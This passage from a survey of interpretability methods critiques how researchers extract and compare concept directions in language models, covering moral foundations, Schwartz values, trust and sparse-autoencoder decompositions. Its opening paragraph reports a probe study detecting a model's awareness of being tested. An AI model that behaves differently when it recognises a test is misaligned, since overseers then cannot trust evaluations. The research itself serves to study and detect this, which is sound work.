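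Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran such a test on Llama-3.1-8B, again for the awareness of being tested. A standard probe, trained on exam questions and chat messages, labelled 94.5% of chat messages as tests when they were laid out like exam questions. When Devbunova trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout, this error fell to 7.2%, so the first probe's reliance on layout came mostly from its training data. But the test prompts and the everyday prompts came from different sources, and the second probe may have learned to recognize those sources.

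Matching can control only for cues that somebody has thought of. Marks and Tegmark, for example, worried that a truth direction might track how probable a sentence is instead of whether it is true. For their plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the sentence. For the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation was −0.63, so including both kinds in the training data removes most of the correlation.

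A probe on an untrained copy of the model can reveal cues that nobody listed. The copy has learned no concepts, so anything that separates the groups there must be another cue, and researchers can treat the probe's AUROC as the floor for the trained model. In the OLMo study, violence and privacy failed this check even after rewording. A classifier that uses only the text gives a similar floor. Noël found that word counts alone separate a standard set of harmful and harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.993, and that length alone reaches 0.80. A high floor doesn't show that the probe uses the same cue, but even an excellent probe score can't rule it out.

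Researchers can reword the test prompts to check whether a probe depends on vocabulary, and test it on a new dataset to check whether it depends on features specific to one dataset. Both changes can introduce new differences between the groups, as paraphrasing did for OLMo, so the groups must still be matched afterward. A failure on new data is also ambiguous unless the researcher reports the AUROC as well as the accuracy at a fixed threshold.

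Bootstrapping measures how much a result depends on the particular examples used. The researcher resamples the examples with replacement, recomputes the result, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results gives an interval around the original score. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* does this for its OR-Bench scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the intervals for the probe and the text classifier overlap, so the margin of 0.03 between them may not reflect a real advantage.

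A probe's direction can be stable across samples and still be the wrong one. With 1,000 texts in each group of the worked example, the phrasing coordinate would come out at 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.05, so nearly every resample would give much the same direction, even though it consists mostly of phrasing. Noël's cosine of 0.9995 between different sets of tasks likewise shows that the direction is stable, but doesn't rule out that it reflects phrasing. Testing for that requires varying the phrasing. Current practice uses one pair of phrasings, but Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models would take about nine, even on assumptions that favour the method.

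## Comparing a model's value concepts with human theories of them

A concept direction is a list of thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell what the concept is made of by reading them. The angles between directions are easier to interpret. If a model's directions for care and sanctity are close together, the two concepts have something in common inside the model. Psychologists have theories about which moral concepts should be related.

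### The cosine matrix

To compare a model's value concepts with a human theory of them, researchers extract a direction for each of several related concepts, using the same model, layer and extraction method. They then compute the cosine between each pair of directions. The OLMo 3 researchers did this for seven kinds of harm, but they had no theory of how the kinds should be related. With a theory, researchers can check whether the pairs it treats as related have larger cosines than the other pairs.

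Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, distinguishes three patterns. In a collapse, all the cosines are near 1, and the model has a single direction for moral content of every kind. In isolation, they are all near 0, and the concepts have nothing in common. Partial overlap, which the paper calls integration, lies in between. To see what the size of a cosine means, suppose that every direction *u*ᵢ combines a component *s*, common to all of them, with a component *e*ᵢ of its own, and that these components are all perpendicular to each other:

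$$u_i = \sqrt{c}\, s + \sqrt{1-c}\, e_i$$

The cosine between any two directions is then *c*, which is also the share of each direction's squared length that comes from the common component.

Comparisons like this work fairly well for emotions. People have rated many words for pleasantness (valence) and intensity (arousal), and *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared those ratings with two-dimensional maps of models' emotion representations. The match was significantly better than chance, estimated by shuffling the emotion labels, at 36 of 42 layers in Google's Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B.

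### Six moral foundations in OLMo

Reblitz-Richardson used a version of moral foundations theory that adds liberty, the concern with oppression, to the standard five foundations. Each of the six foundations had 40 pairs of sentences, with a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic in each pair, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the pairs from hand-written examples, and automatic filters screened them. A linear probe trained on 32 of a foundation's pairs gave the direction for that foundation.

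The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small base model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). At layer 7, the cosines between pairs of the six directions were all positive and averaged 0.26. The average ranged from 0.23 to 0.27 across layers 6 to 15, where the directions were reasonably stable under bootstrapping. The average was similar in a larger OLMo-2 model and in OLMoE, which routes each token through a few of many small subnetworks. By the formula, about a quarter of each direction is common to all six.

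The paper also reports that the six directions span five dimensions at every layer. Five is the most its method can give for six directions, and random directions also give five. The result therefore rules out a collapse into fewer dimensions, but it doesn't show whether the directions overlap or are isolated from one another.

The overlap might come from the method, since probes that contrast striking sentences with bland ones could all share a component for strikingness. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between them was 0.013. But when six non-moral concepts were all contrasted with one shared pool of 40 neutral statements, the average rose to 0.53. That is close to the 0.5 in the example of violence and privacy, which also shared a contrast set. Giving every sentence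 its own neutral partner avoids the problem.

These controls show that the method doesn't produce overlap between unrelated concepts. They are weaker evidence that the overlap is special to morality, because the six foundations are all kinds of moral concern, while tense and topic are unrelated to each other and to loyalty. Six kinds of sport or illness would have been a closer comparison, and they might well overlap too.

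The paper's replication on other material adds little. It uses 30 scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which psychologists wrote and validated, and finds average cosines of 0.42 to 0.62 between directions for different foundations. But here it contrasts every foundation with the same neutral baseline, and unrelated concepts reached 0.53 with a shared baseline. The two sets of material also gave largely different directions for the same foundation, with cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21.

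Another open problem, noted by Reblitz-Richardson, is that the common component may be emotional charge. Betraying someone is morally worse than greeting them, but it is also more unpleasant. The non-moral set had only one emotional concept, sentiment, so it could not reveal a component that emotional concepts share. This is a serious worry because valence is prominent in models. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the main axis of variation among emotion directions correlated at 0.89 with the model's own valence ratings. The missing control would contrast pleasant and unpleasant events of no moral significance, such as a storm or a recovery from illness, with matched neutral ones. If the resulting directions overlapped with the foundations as much as the foundations overlap with each other, the common component would not be specifically moral.

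The cosines also bear on the dispute between moral foundations theory and the harm-based theory of Schein and Gray. Yu and colleagues, in their study of 14 models, take the separation of the foundations as support for moral foundations theory. This is weak support, because probes for any distinguishable topics would give separate directions. A sharper test is to compare care, the foundation concerned with harm, with the other foundations. If harm were the common element, we would expect care to be the most like the others. In the three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson publishes all the cosines, care is the least like the others, with an average cosine of 0.23 at layer 7 compared with 0.29 for loyalty and authority. This is some evidence against harm as the common element, at least in one small model and with these sentences.

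### The missing division into two groups

Moral foundations theory predicts that the individualizing foundations, which in the paper include liberty, resemble each other more than they resemble the binding ones. At layer 7, the average cosine similarity was 0.265 within the two groups and 0.260 between them, practically no difference. No layer showed the predicted division.

To test this, Reblitz-Richardson compared the predicted division with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten possible divisions, including the predicted one, so even if it had fitted best, the *p*-value would have been 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The actual *p*-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. Dividing eight concepts into two groups of four would allow 35 divisions and a smallest *p*-value of about 0.03.

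Much of the mismatch comes from liberty. In the published cosines, liberty is closest to authority and loyalty, perhaps because sentences about oppression and obedience both concern power. Removing liberty leaves the standard five foundations, and the average cosine at layer 7 is then 0.28 within the groups and 0.24 between them. The predicted division also ranks first or second of ten at each of the three layers. This recalculation was made after seeing the results, so it can't confirm the theory, but whether the two groups appear clearly depends on where liberty is placed.

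According to the paper, the most consistent pattern is that care and sanctity belong together. They fall into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, and care can be described as protecting people and sanctity as protecting sacred things. But their cosine similarity is below average at all three published layers (0.23 at layer 7, against 0.26 overall). The clustering method has to join every concept to something, so care and sanctity may end up together mainly because the other foundations are closer to each other.

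### Early timing and the role of the training text

Ai2 publishes saved copies of OLMo-2 1B from early in its training. The average cosine among the six directions was 0.06 in the untrained network and 0.31 after 2,000 steps. It peaked at 0.34 after 5,000 steps, less than 1% of the full training, then declined to 0.29 by step 36,000. Part of the rise may come from the probes improving. At the start, the probes perform at chance and their directions are mostly noise, and noisy directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular whatever the model represents.

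The early structure could consist of relations among moral words. The companion paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), reports that counting words is enough to sort the moral sentences from the neutral ones with 86% accuracy. It also tests sentences whose moral status depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Probes on ordinary moral words passed 70% accuracy after 1,000 steps of the model's training, while probes on the contextual sentences took about 5,000. By the end of the model's training, the contextual probes were about 85% accurate on types of sentence they hadn't been trained on, compared with 60% for word counts. So the model does learn something about morality beyond vocabulary, but the six foundation directions all come from the sentences that can be identified as moral by single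 words.

The paper attributes the arrangement of the foundations to "corpus statistics", meaning which moral ideas occur in similar contexts in the training text. It infers this because the arrangement looks much the same in models of different size and design, but it doesn't measure any text. These models learned from similar text, which fits the claim. However, they were also all tested on the same 240 pairs that Claude wrote, so the arrangement could come from those pairs. Since Ai2 publishes its training data, someone could count how often the foundations' vocabularies occur together and check whether the counts predict the cosines.

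### Dilemmas

If the foundations are real parts of the model's moral concepts, a conflict between two of them should involve both directions. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson had Claude write 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. A probe for each kind of dilemma gives a direction *w*, and the measure is the share of its squared length that lies in the plane of the two foundation directions *A* and *B*:

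$$S = \lVert \mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{span}(A,B)}\, w \rVert^2$$

This share averaged about 12%, or 2.7 times the 4.4% for planes of two foundations that the dilemma did not involve. These figures use the best layer for each dilemma, which makes the result look stronger. Averaged over all layers, they are 9.1% and 3.9%, a ratio of 2.3. The two foundations usually contributed about equally.

The paper concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself", because some 88% of a dilemma's direction lies outside the plane. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The dilemmas are stories and the foundation sentences are plain statements, and the paper's own analysis suggests that this difference in style separates the two sets of directions. With only 16 training pairs per dilemma, noise also makes up some of the 88%. The equal contributions could also arise without a sense of conflict,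 since a text that mentions both suffering and rules would produce them. A better control would be stories that involve two foundations without conflict between them.

### A theory that predicts every angle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20 values spaced 18° apart, so the predicted cosine for two values *k* steps apart is cos(*k* × 18°). This gives 190 predictions, one for each pair of values, whereas the foundations give only a single division into two groups.

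For each value, they contrasted answers that express it with value-neutral answers to the same question. Before computing the cosines, they subtracted the average of all 20 directions. This removes the component that all the values share, which Reblitz-Richardson's average cosine measures. The cosines can therefore no longer be used to distinguish collapse from isolation, but they show more clearly which values are relatively close.

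In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the difference of means had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the theory's predictions, and the best of seven extraction methods reached 0.51. In the instruction-tuned version, the same two methods gave 0.24 and 0.33. Methods that search for any direction that changes the model's answers gave correlations close to zero, although their directions changed the answers almost as well. The match to the theory therefore depends on the extraction method as well as the model.

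The reported significance (*p* < 10⁻¹³) is overstated because it treats 190 cosines as independent when they all come from 20 directions. The labelling may also have inflated the correlation. Most of the answers come from arguments that annotators could label with several values. If they often gave neighbouring values to the same argument, that argument contributed to both directions and made them more similar. When Abootorabi and colleagues preferred arguments with a single label, the correlation for the difference of means fell from 0.46 to 0.32. About half of the arguments still had several labels, so shared labels may account for more of the correlation than this drop. But the drop may partly reflect the different selection of arguments, since the correlation for the model's unprocessed activations also fell.

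Other studies of Schwartz's values also find a partial match. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracts two directions for each value, one from a model's spontaneous answers and one from answers written under an instruction to hold that value. The part the two directions share reproduces Schwartz's circle fairly well, but the difference between them does not. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) reports that values in the same part of the circle tend to have similar directions, but so do security and self-direction, which the theory treats as opposed.

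Abootorabi and colleagues also tested six moral foundations, replacing fairness with equality and proportionality and leaving out liberty. Using the difference of means, they found that cosines between foundations in the same predicted group were about 0.10 higher than cosines between foundations in different groups, in both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They give no significance test, and they count proportionality as binding, although it was once part of fairness. Still, the result agrees with the OLMo cosines when liberty is left out.

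### Five human models of trust

Researchers in psychology, management and computing have proposed many accounts of trust. In an influential 1995 account, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party because of what the person expects that party to do. Trust depends on how the person sees the other party's ability, benevolence (whether that party means them well) and integrity, and it leads people to take risks.

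Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, compared this account and four others with the concept of trust in GPT-J-6B, an open base model that EleutherAI released in 2021. They reduced each account to a list of concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories that show it and 100 that show its opposite, all about Katherine and Alice, two software engineers on the same team. The concept's direction was the difference of means between the two sets, averaged over all 28 layers of GPT-J. The researchers computed the cosine between this direction and the one for Katherine's trust in Alice. They set the threshold for a close match at 0.6, which only a fifth of the pairs in a separate set of mostly emotional concepts exceeded.

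| Account | What trust rests on | Average cosine | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | Beliefs about the other's competence, willingness and predictability | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | An estimated probability that the other will act helpfully, or at least harmlessly | 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | Judgments of reliability, and emotional bonds | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | A general tendency to trust, institutional safeguards and first beliefs about the other | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
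| Mayer | Perceived ability, benevolence and integrity | 0.45 | 5 of 9 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J's concept of trust is closest to Castelfranchi's account, which has the highest average and the most concepts above the threshold. But that account also has the longest list of concepts, and a slightly larger proportion of McKnight's are above the threshold. The top four averages are within 0.07 of each other, the accounts share many concepts, and the study gives no margins of error. McAllister's list contains nothing about emotional bonds, so the study didn't test half of his theory.

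Mayer's average is low because benevolence had a cosine of −0.14 with trust and risk had one of −0.85. Without these two concepts, the average would be 0.72, nearly as high as Castelfranchi's. Debnath and colleagues infer that GPT-J doesn't associate them with trust the way Mayer's theory does.

Another possible explanation is the choice of opposites in the stories. Alice's benevolence (she kindly helps Katherine) is almost the same behaviour as her willingness to help, which had a cosine of 0.89 with trust. But in the stories without willingness she merely doesn't help, while in those without benevolence she deliberately causes trouble. Subtracting sabotage gives a different direction from subtracting a polite refusal, so the negative cosine may have more to do with sabotage than with benevolence. Similarly, stories about taking risks probably contain more danger and tension than stories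 about declining to, while stories about trust probably contain less than stories about distrust. That alone could make the directions for risk and trust almost opposite.

In Mayer's theory, trust leads to risk-taking. This doesn't imply that the two concepts are similar, because a cause needn't resemble its effect. Smoking leads to cancer, for example, but texts about smoking and texts about cancer have different subjects. Averaging the cosines over a list of concepts ignores each concept's role in the theory, such as cause or effect.

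The choice of model is a smaller problem than these, but it limits what anyone can conclude about current systems. GPT-J is five years old and never had the assistant training that might change a concept like trust. The office setting limits the conclusions more. Trust among colleagues is largely a matter of competence and reliability, which favours accounts that emphasize them. The accounts could rank differently for trust in a doctor, a stranger or a spouse.

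Averaging over layers is also questionable, because concepts may take shape at different depths. In addition, Reblitz-Richardson found that activations in OLMo-2 1B grow about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. If GPT-J is similar, the late layers dominate the averaged direction. Computing the cosines layer by layer would show whether the order of the five accounts still holds, and the researchers already had the activations they needed to do this.

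### Trustworthiness in personal narratives

*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) studies whether readers find a writer trustworthy, which is a different kind of trust. It uses 1,400 personal accounts of buying or using a product. Readers had rated how trustworthy each account was, and the writers had reported their emotions and their appraisals (judgments about the situation, such as how fair it was or who was responsible).

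The researchers gave the accounts to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, told each model to judge trustworthiness, and trained a probe on every attention head. The best heads separated high from low trustworthiness with accuracies of 67%, 62% and 67%, respectively. These scores are modest, and each is the best from roughly 800 to 1,000 heads tested on about 280 accounts. If high and low ratings were equally common, the best of that many independent probes guessing at random would reach about 60%. The signal in Llama and Mistral is probably real, but Qwen's best head is barely above that chance level.

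Probes for fairness, certainty and the writer's own responsibility did well in all three models, while those for difficulty and disgust did poorly. Yeo and colleagues take this to mean that the models' representations of trustworthiness are tied to the appraisals people base their trust on. But they trained a separate probe for each appraisal and never compared its direction with the one for trustworthiness. Fairness may be easy to read from an account simply because writers complain about being cheated, even if the model doesn't use the complaint to judge their honesty. The F1 scores for different appraisals are also hard to compare, because F1 is higher for labels that apply to most accounts. Measuring the cosines between the trust and appraisal directions would be a first step towards showing that fairness is a component of perceived trustworthiness.

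### What a mismatch can mean

When a model's cosines disagree with a theory, the cause may be the example texts rather than badly learned concepts. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) arranges 171 emotions by their directions in a Gemma base model, and 93 of them fall on the unpleasant side. The list contained many unpleasant emotions, so this count doesn't show that the model represents emotions too negatively. Human ratings of pleasantness were available for 161 of the words and predicted that 101 of these would fall on the unpleasant side, more than the 88 that the model put there.

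A model's value concepts may fail to match a human theory because the theory is wrong or because it describes something other than concepts. The main support for grouping the moral foundations comes from surveys, where people who value loyalty also tend to value authority. That correlation between people's values doesn't imply that sentences about loyalty resemble sentences about authority. Schwartz's circle also comes from questionnaires, and human answers reproduce it only approximately, so even a model with perfectly human concepts would not match it exactly.

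Researchers can attribute a mismatch to the model only after they have accounted for both of these possibilities. The most direct way to do this would be to ask people to rate how similar the example texts are, compare their ratings with the cosines, and repeat the comparison on a second set of texts. If the ratings and the cosines disagreed on both sets, the model would probably be organizing the concepts differently from people. Neither the OLMo study nor the GPT-J study collected such ratings, so people might also find the stories about risk quite unlike the stories about trust.

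## Breaking a concept into sparse features

The cosine between two concept directions measures how much they have in common but doesn't identify the common part. About a quarter of each of Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions is shared by all six, and that quarter could be moral disapproval, unpleasantness or something else. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a way to find out by supplying a dictionary of many thousands of directions. Researchers can try to express a concept as a combination of a few of them. If a direction for recipes turns up in a concept of harm, they can test whether the model uses that direction.

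### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate, fairly simple network that researchers train on a language model's activations, usually those of a single layer. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design. An encoder converts an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

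Each row of the matrix *W*enc measures how well the activation matches one feature, and the bias *b*enc raises or lowers the result by a fixed amount. The function σ sets negative results to zero and, in some designs, weak positive ones too. The resulting list is much longer than the activation but mostly zeros. One SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, and about 64 features are active on any one token.

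A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, which is what the feature adds to the activation when it is active. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes lists with too much activity, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some SAEs, including the one for Llama, fix the number of active features instead.

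Researchers have to infer what a feature means from the texts that activate it, because this procedure doesn't label features. Yu and colleagues ran 50,000 web documents through each model they studied. For each feature, they collected the 40 texts that activated it most strongly and gave GPT-5.1 the passage around the peak activation in each text. They told it to describe the common pattern neutrally and to assign a moral foundation only if the passages strongly supported one.

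### Three ways to decompose a concept

The simplest way to decompose a concept direction *v* is to compute its cosine with every decoder direction and list the features with the highest values. Yu and colleagues do this and keep the top ten. This method always returns ten features, even if *v* is meaningless. Among 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match for any *v* would have a cosine of about 0.07, so the ranking needs to be compared with a random baseline.

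A high rank also doesn't mean that a feature adds anything to those ranked above it. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and *v* equals the first. The ranking gives them 1.0 and 0.9 and lists both, although the first alone accounts for all of *v*. Real dictionaries contain many near-duplicates, so a list of ten features may describe only two or three components.

Fitting *v* as a sparse sum avoids this. The researcher looks for a small set of features and coefficients *c*ᵢ that minimize

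$$\Big\lVert v - \sum_i c_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

A simple algorithm takes the feature closest to *v*, subtracts its contribution, and then finds the feature closest to the remainder. In the example, the remainder is zero after one step, so the algorithm never selects the duplicate.

The remaining method leaves *v* aside and compares how active each feature is on texts with the concept and on texts without it. For a difference of means this gives a decomposition directly. Each activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error ε, and the decoder's bias cancels in the subtraction, so

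$$\mu^{+} - \mu^{-} = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{+} - \bar f_i^{-}\right) d_i + \left(\bar\varepsilon^{+} - \bar\varepsilon^{-}\right)$$

where the bars stand for averages over each group. A feature's coefficient is its average strength on the positive texts minus its average strength on the negative ones. The error term matters, because anything the SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from the list.

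### Why the encoder misreads a concept direction

It may seem easier to treat *v* as if it were an activation and put it through the encoder. This goes wrong because a concept direction usually has negative parts. Suppose

$$v = 0.7a + 0.5b - 0.51c$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are perpendicular feature directions of length one. The squared length is 0.49 + 0.25 + 0.26 = 1. An encoder that outputs only non-negative values can at best return 0.7 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0 for *c*. It loses *c* completely, and with it 26% of the squared length. If *v* is a harm direction, *c* might be a feature for friendliness that the harmless examples had more of, and the researcher would never learn that friendliness was involved.

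The lost part can also show up as a different feature. Suppose the dictionary contains a feature *e* that is perpendicular to *a* and *b* and has a cosine of −0.82 with *c*. Its match with *v* is then −0.51 × −0.82, or about 0.42, so the encoder may activate *e*.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found both problems in a real model. They extracted a direction for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of positive and negative prompts in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones, so the direction should have had negative coefficients for about half of them. The encoder gave one such feature a strength of zero. It also activated a different feature that was rarely active on any of the prompts, because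 the two features point in roughly opposite directions (cosine −0.82).

Another problem is that the encoder's bias dominates the result, because the corrigibility direction is much shorter than a normal activation. When Mayne and colleagues encoded a vector of zeros, four of the five strongest features were the same as for corrigibility, and the strongest had nearly the same value (89 against 95). Lengthening the direction doesn't solve this. The bias is there to offset a constant part that real activations have whatever the text. The direction was made by subtracting one set of activations from another, which removes the constant part, and rescaling cannot restore it.

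The three methods above avoid the problem with the bias because they don't put *v* through the encoder, but they can still lose negative parts. A top-ten list omits every feature with a negative cosine, and a sparse sum omits them if its coefficients must be positive. If the coefficients can be negative, features that point in nearly opposite directions allow several sums that fit about equally well but suggest different interpretations. Mayne and colleagues therefore propose comparing feature activity on positive and negative texts, which keeps negative differences and gives the encoder only real activations. They concede that this uses the SAE twice for every pair, so its errors may add up. Like any contrast between two sets of texts, the method also picks up unintended differences, such as grammar.

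### Features as units

Even a perfect decomposition can only use the features in the SAE's dictionary, and those features depend on the dictionary's size. A feature in a small SAE often corresponds to several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In one case that Leask and colleagues cite, a single feature for base64-encoded text became three, for letters, digits and encoded characters. A feature for threats could likewise split into features for threats of violence, legal threats and blackmail. So the number of components in a concept of harm depends partly on how large an SAE researchers chose to train.

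Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs only make finer distinctions by moving features one at a time from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Some of the transplanted features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing that information altogether. A component of a concept may therefore be absent from a decomposition because the SAE has no feature for it.

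Features can also be combinations of simpler concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, but each description uses two of them, one for colour and one for shape. With nine features, one for each combination, a blue square needs only one. The penalty on active features therefore favours the nine, although "blue square" isn't a basic unit. Leask and colleagues tested for this by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into scientist, Germany and famous person, among others. Similarly, a feature for abuse of a particular group could combine hostility with the group's name. Someone who found that feature in a harm direction might accept it as a legitimate part of harm without noticing that it includes the name.

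Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word because the correct answer is always known. One feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B appeared to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on the word "short". Instead, a feature specific to "short" was active, and its decoder direction included a small component of the S direction. Removing this feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect if they took out the S component first.

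The sparsity penalty explains this too. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so an SAE that stores both facts in one feature needs only one active feature instead of two. In a simulation with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found that the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested on real language models. Harm has the same structure, because every threat of violence is a case of harm. A general harm feature could therefore stay inactive on the texts that activate a more specific feature.

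Absorption also makes ranking features by cosine unreliable. The feature for "short" had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature usually does, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main feature usually would. A researcher who kept only the features with the highest cosines would probably discard the one responsible for the model's answer.

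What an SAE can represent also depends on its training text. A dictionary built from web pages may have no good feature for the way an assistant declines a request, because web pages rarely contain such passages. For the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Yu and colleagues used SAEs trained on a mixture of ordinary text and chat data. For the base version of Llama, they used one trained on the web-based collection SlimPajama. The SAEs also select their active features by different rules. Yu and colleagues report that the base model's features align best with fairness and loyalty and the assistant's with care and sanctity. They attribute the shift to assistant training, but the change of SAE could also have produced it. Applying the same SAE to both versions would be a way to check.

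Labeling the features introduces further errors. A label describes the texts on which a feature is most strongly active, which may differ from the texts on which it is usually active. In the study by Yu and colleagues, three psychologists and two computer scientists checked the moral labels that GPT-5.1 had given to features and corrected about 8% of them. In rare cases GPT-5.1 had described content that did not appear in the passages. The experts did not review the other features, so they would not have found any moral features that GPT-5.1 had missed.

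### Moral foundations in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues have made the most extensive attempt so far to break moral concepts into features. They studied base and assistant versions of seven models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the five standard concerns, or foundations, of moral foundations theory. For the decomposition, they compared one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, such as a girl laughing at a classmate who forgets her lines in a play, with scenarios that only breach a social convention. All the scenarios have the same format and average 12 to 15 words, so length and grammar can't explain much of the difference between the two kinds.

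A drawback of the contrast with social norms is that it subtracts whatever moral and conventional violations have in common, perhaps including the sense that somebody has behaved badly. The resulting care direction represents what separates cruelty from bad manners, which is narrower than what separates cruelty from ordinary events. But the contrast also makes the direction less likely to represent mostly unpleasantness. Yu and colleagues also scored the sentiment of the scenarios with a tool based on word lists, and found that the moral ones were not consistently more negative. That check is weak, because the tool scored the loyalty scenarios as the most positive of all even though they describe betrayal, probably because it was counting words like "friend".

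They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. The seven base models already separated all five foundations from the social-norm baseline, so assistant training can't be the source of the distinction. The separation was modest, though. Qwen2.5-7B did best, with an average AUROC of 0.66. Across the seven models, the median was 0.61 for authority, the strongest foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the weakest. These figures come from the best layer for each foundation, which was chosen using the same posts and only from layers where the moral posts scored higher than the baseline posts. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts scored lower than the baseline posts at a third of the layers. Assistant training reduced that to 4%, so it seems to have made this model's moral directions more consistent from layer to layer.

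Yu and colleagues also compared the foundations with each other. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, and sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12. These results complicate their case for moral foundations theory because, like the OLMo cosines, they do not match the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations.

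### What the feature tables contain

Yu and colleagues decomposed the foundations in the four models that had suitable public SAEs, listing the ten features closest to each foundation at every fourth layer. Their main example is that care in the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B divides into physical suffering and emotional distress. Their table supports the physical suffering part with a feature for graphic descriptions of extreme suffering. For emotional distress, they cite a feature at layer 19 that the table lists under authority, with a label about organizational management. They may have meant a neighbouring feature at the same layer, whose label mentions traumatic tragedies and whose sample text is about school shootings. The division is plausible, but the published evidence for emotional distress is thin.

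Other entries in the tables don't look moral:

| Model | Listed under | What the feature responds to, according to its label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, assistant | Fairness | The quality of scientific evidence |
| Llama-3.1-8B, assistant | Authority | Mentions of assistants and their job titles |
| Llama-3.1-8B, assistant | Authority | Polite answers in the style of an expert |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | Care | Commemorations of achievements or battles |
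| Qwen2.5-7B, assistant | Care | Healthy, low-calorie food |
| Qwen3-30B, base | Authority | The founding of institutions |

Some of these features probably represent topics that accompany a moral concern. People who write about caring for others often write about health, which is closely related to diet, and people who write about authority mention institutions and job titles. If so, these features are correlated cues in the model's own concept and could contaminate it. The feature for expert-style answers is more surprising because it represents a style of writing. If it belongs to the model's concept of authority, the model may treat a confident tone as a sign of legitimate authority, as many people do.

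A less interesting possibility is that the feature's label or moral category is wrong. GPT-5.1 had to choose from five foundations or "none", and healthy food is an odd example of care under any definition. The feature may also contribute very little, since a feature can rank in the top ten without a high cosine. One could tell these explanations apart by removing the food feature from the care direction and seeing whether scores on the Reddit posts change.

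The tables can't show how common such components are. The ranking for the Llama assistant has 350 places, ten for each of five foundations at each of seven layers, but the table has about 25 entries, all with moral labels. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the other features GPT-5.1 classified as having no moral content. Features in that group would be the most useful for an audit.

The tables also seem to contain duplicates. For the last layer examined in Qwen3-30B, five authority features have labels about institutions and their programmes or founding. Two of them have the same sample text about an Irish tree-planting policy, and two others have the same text about a decision by Donald Trump. These features may be near-copies, like the two features with a cosine of 0.9. In the Llama tables, two of the base model's features have the same layer and number as features of the assistant,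 but different labels. Feature numbers are arbitrary in separately trained dictionaries, so two matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and some entries may belong to the wrong SAE.

### Ten features against the whole direction

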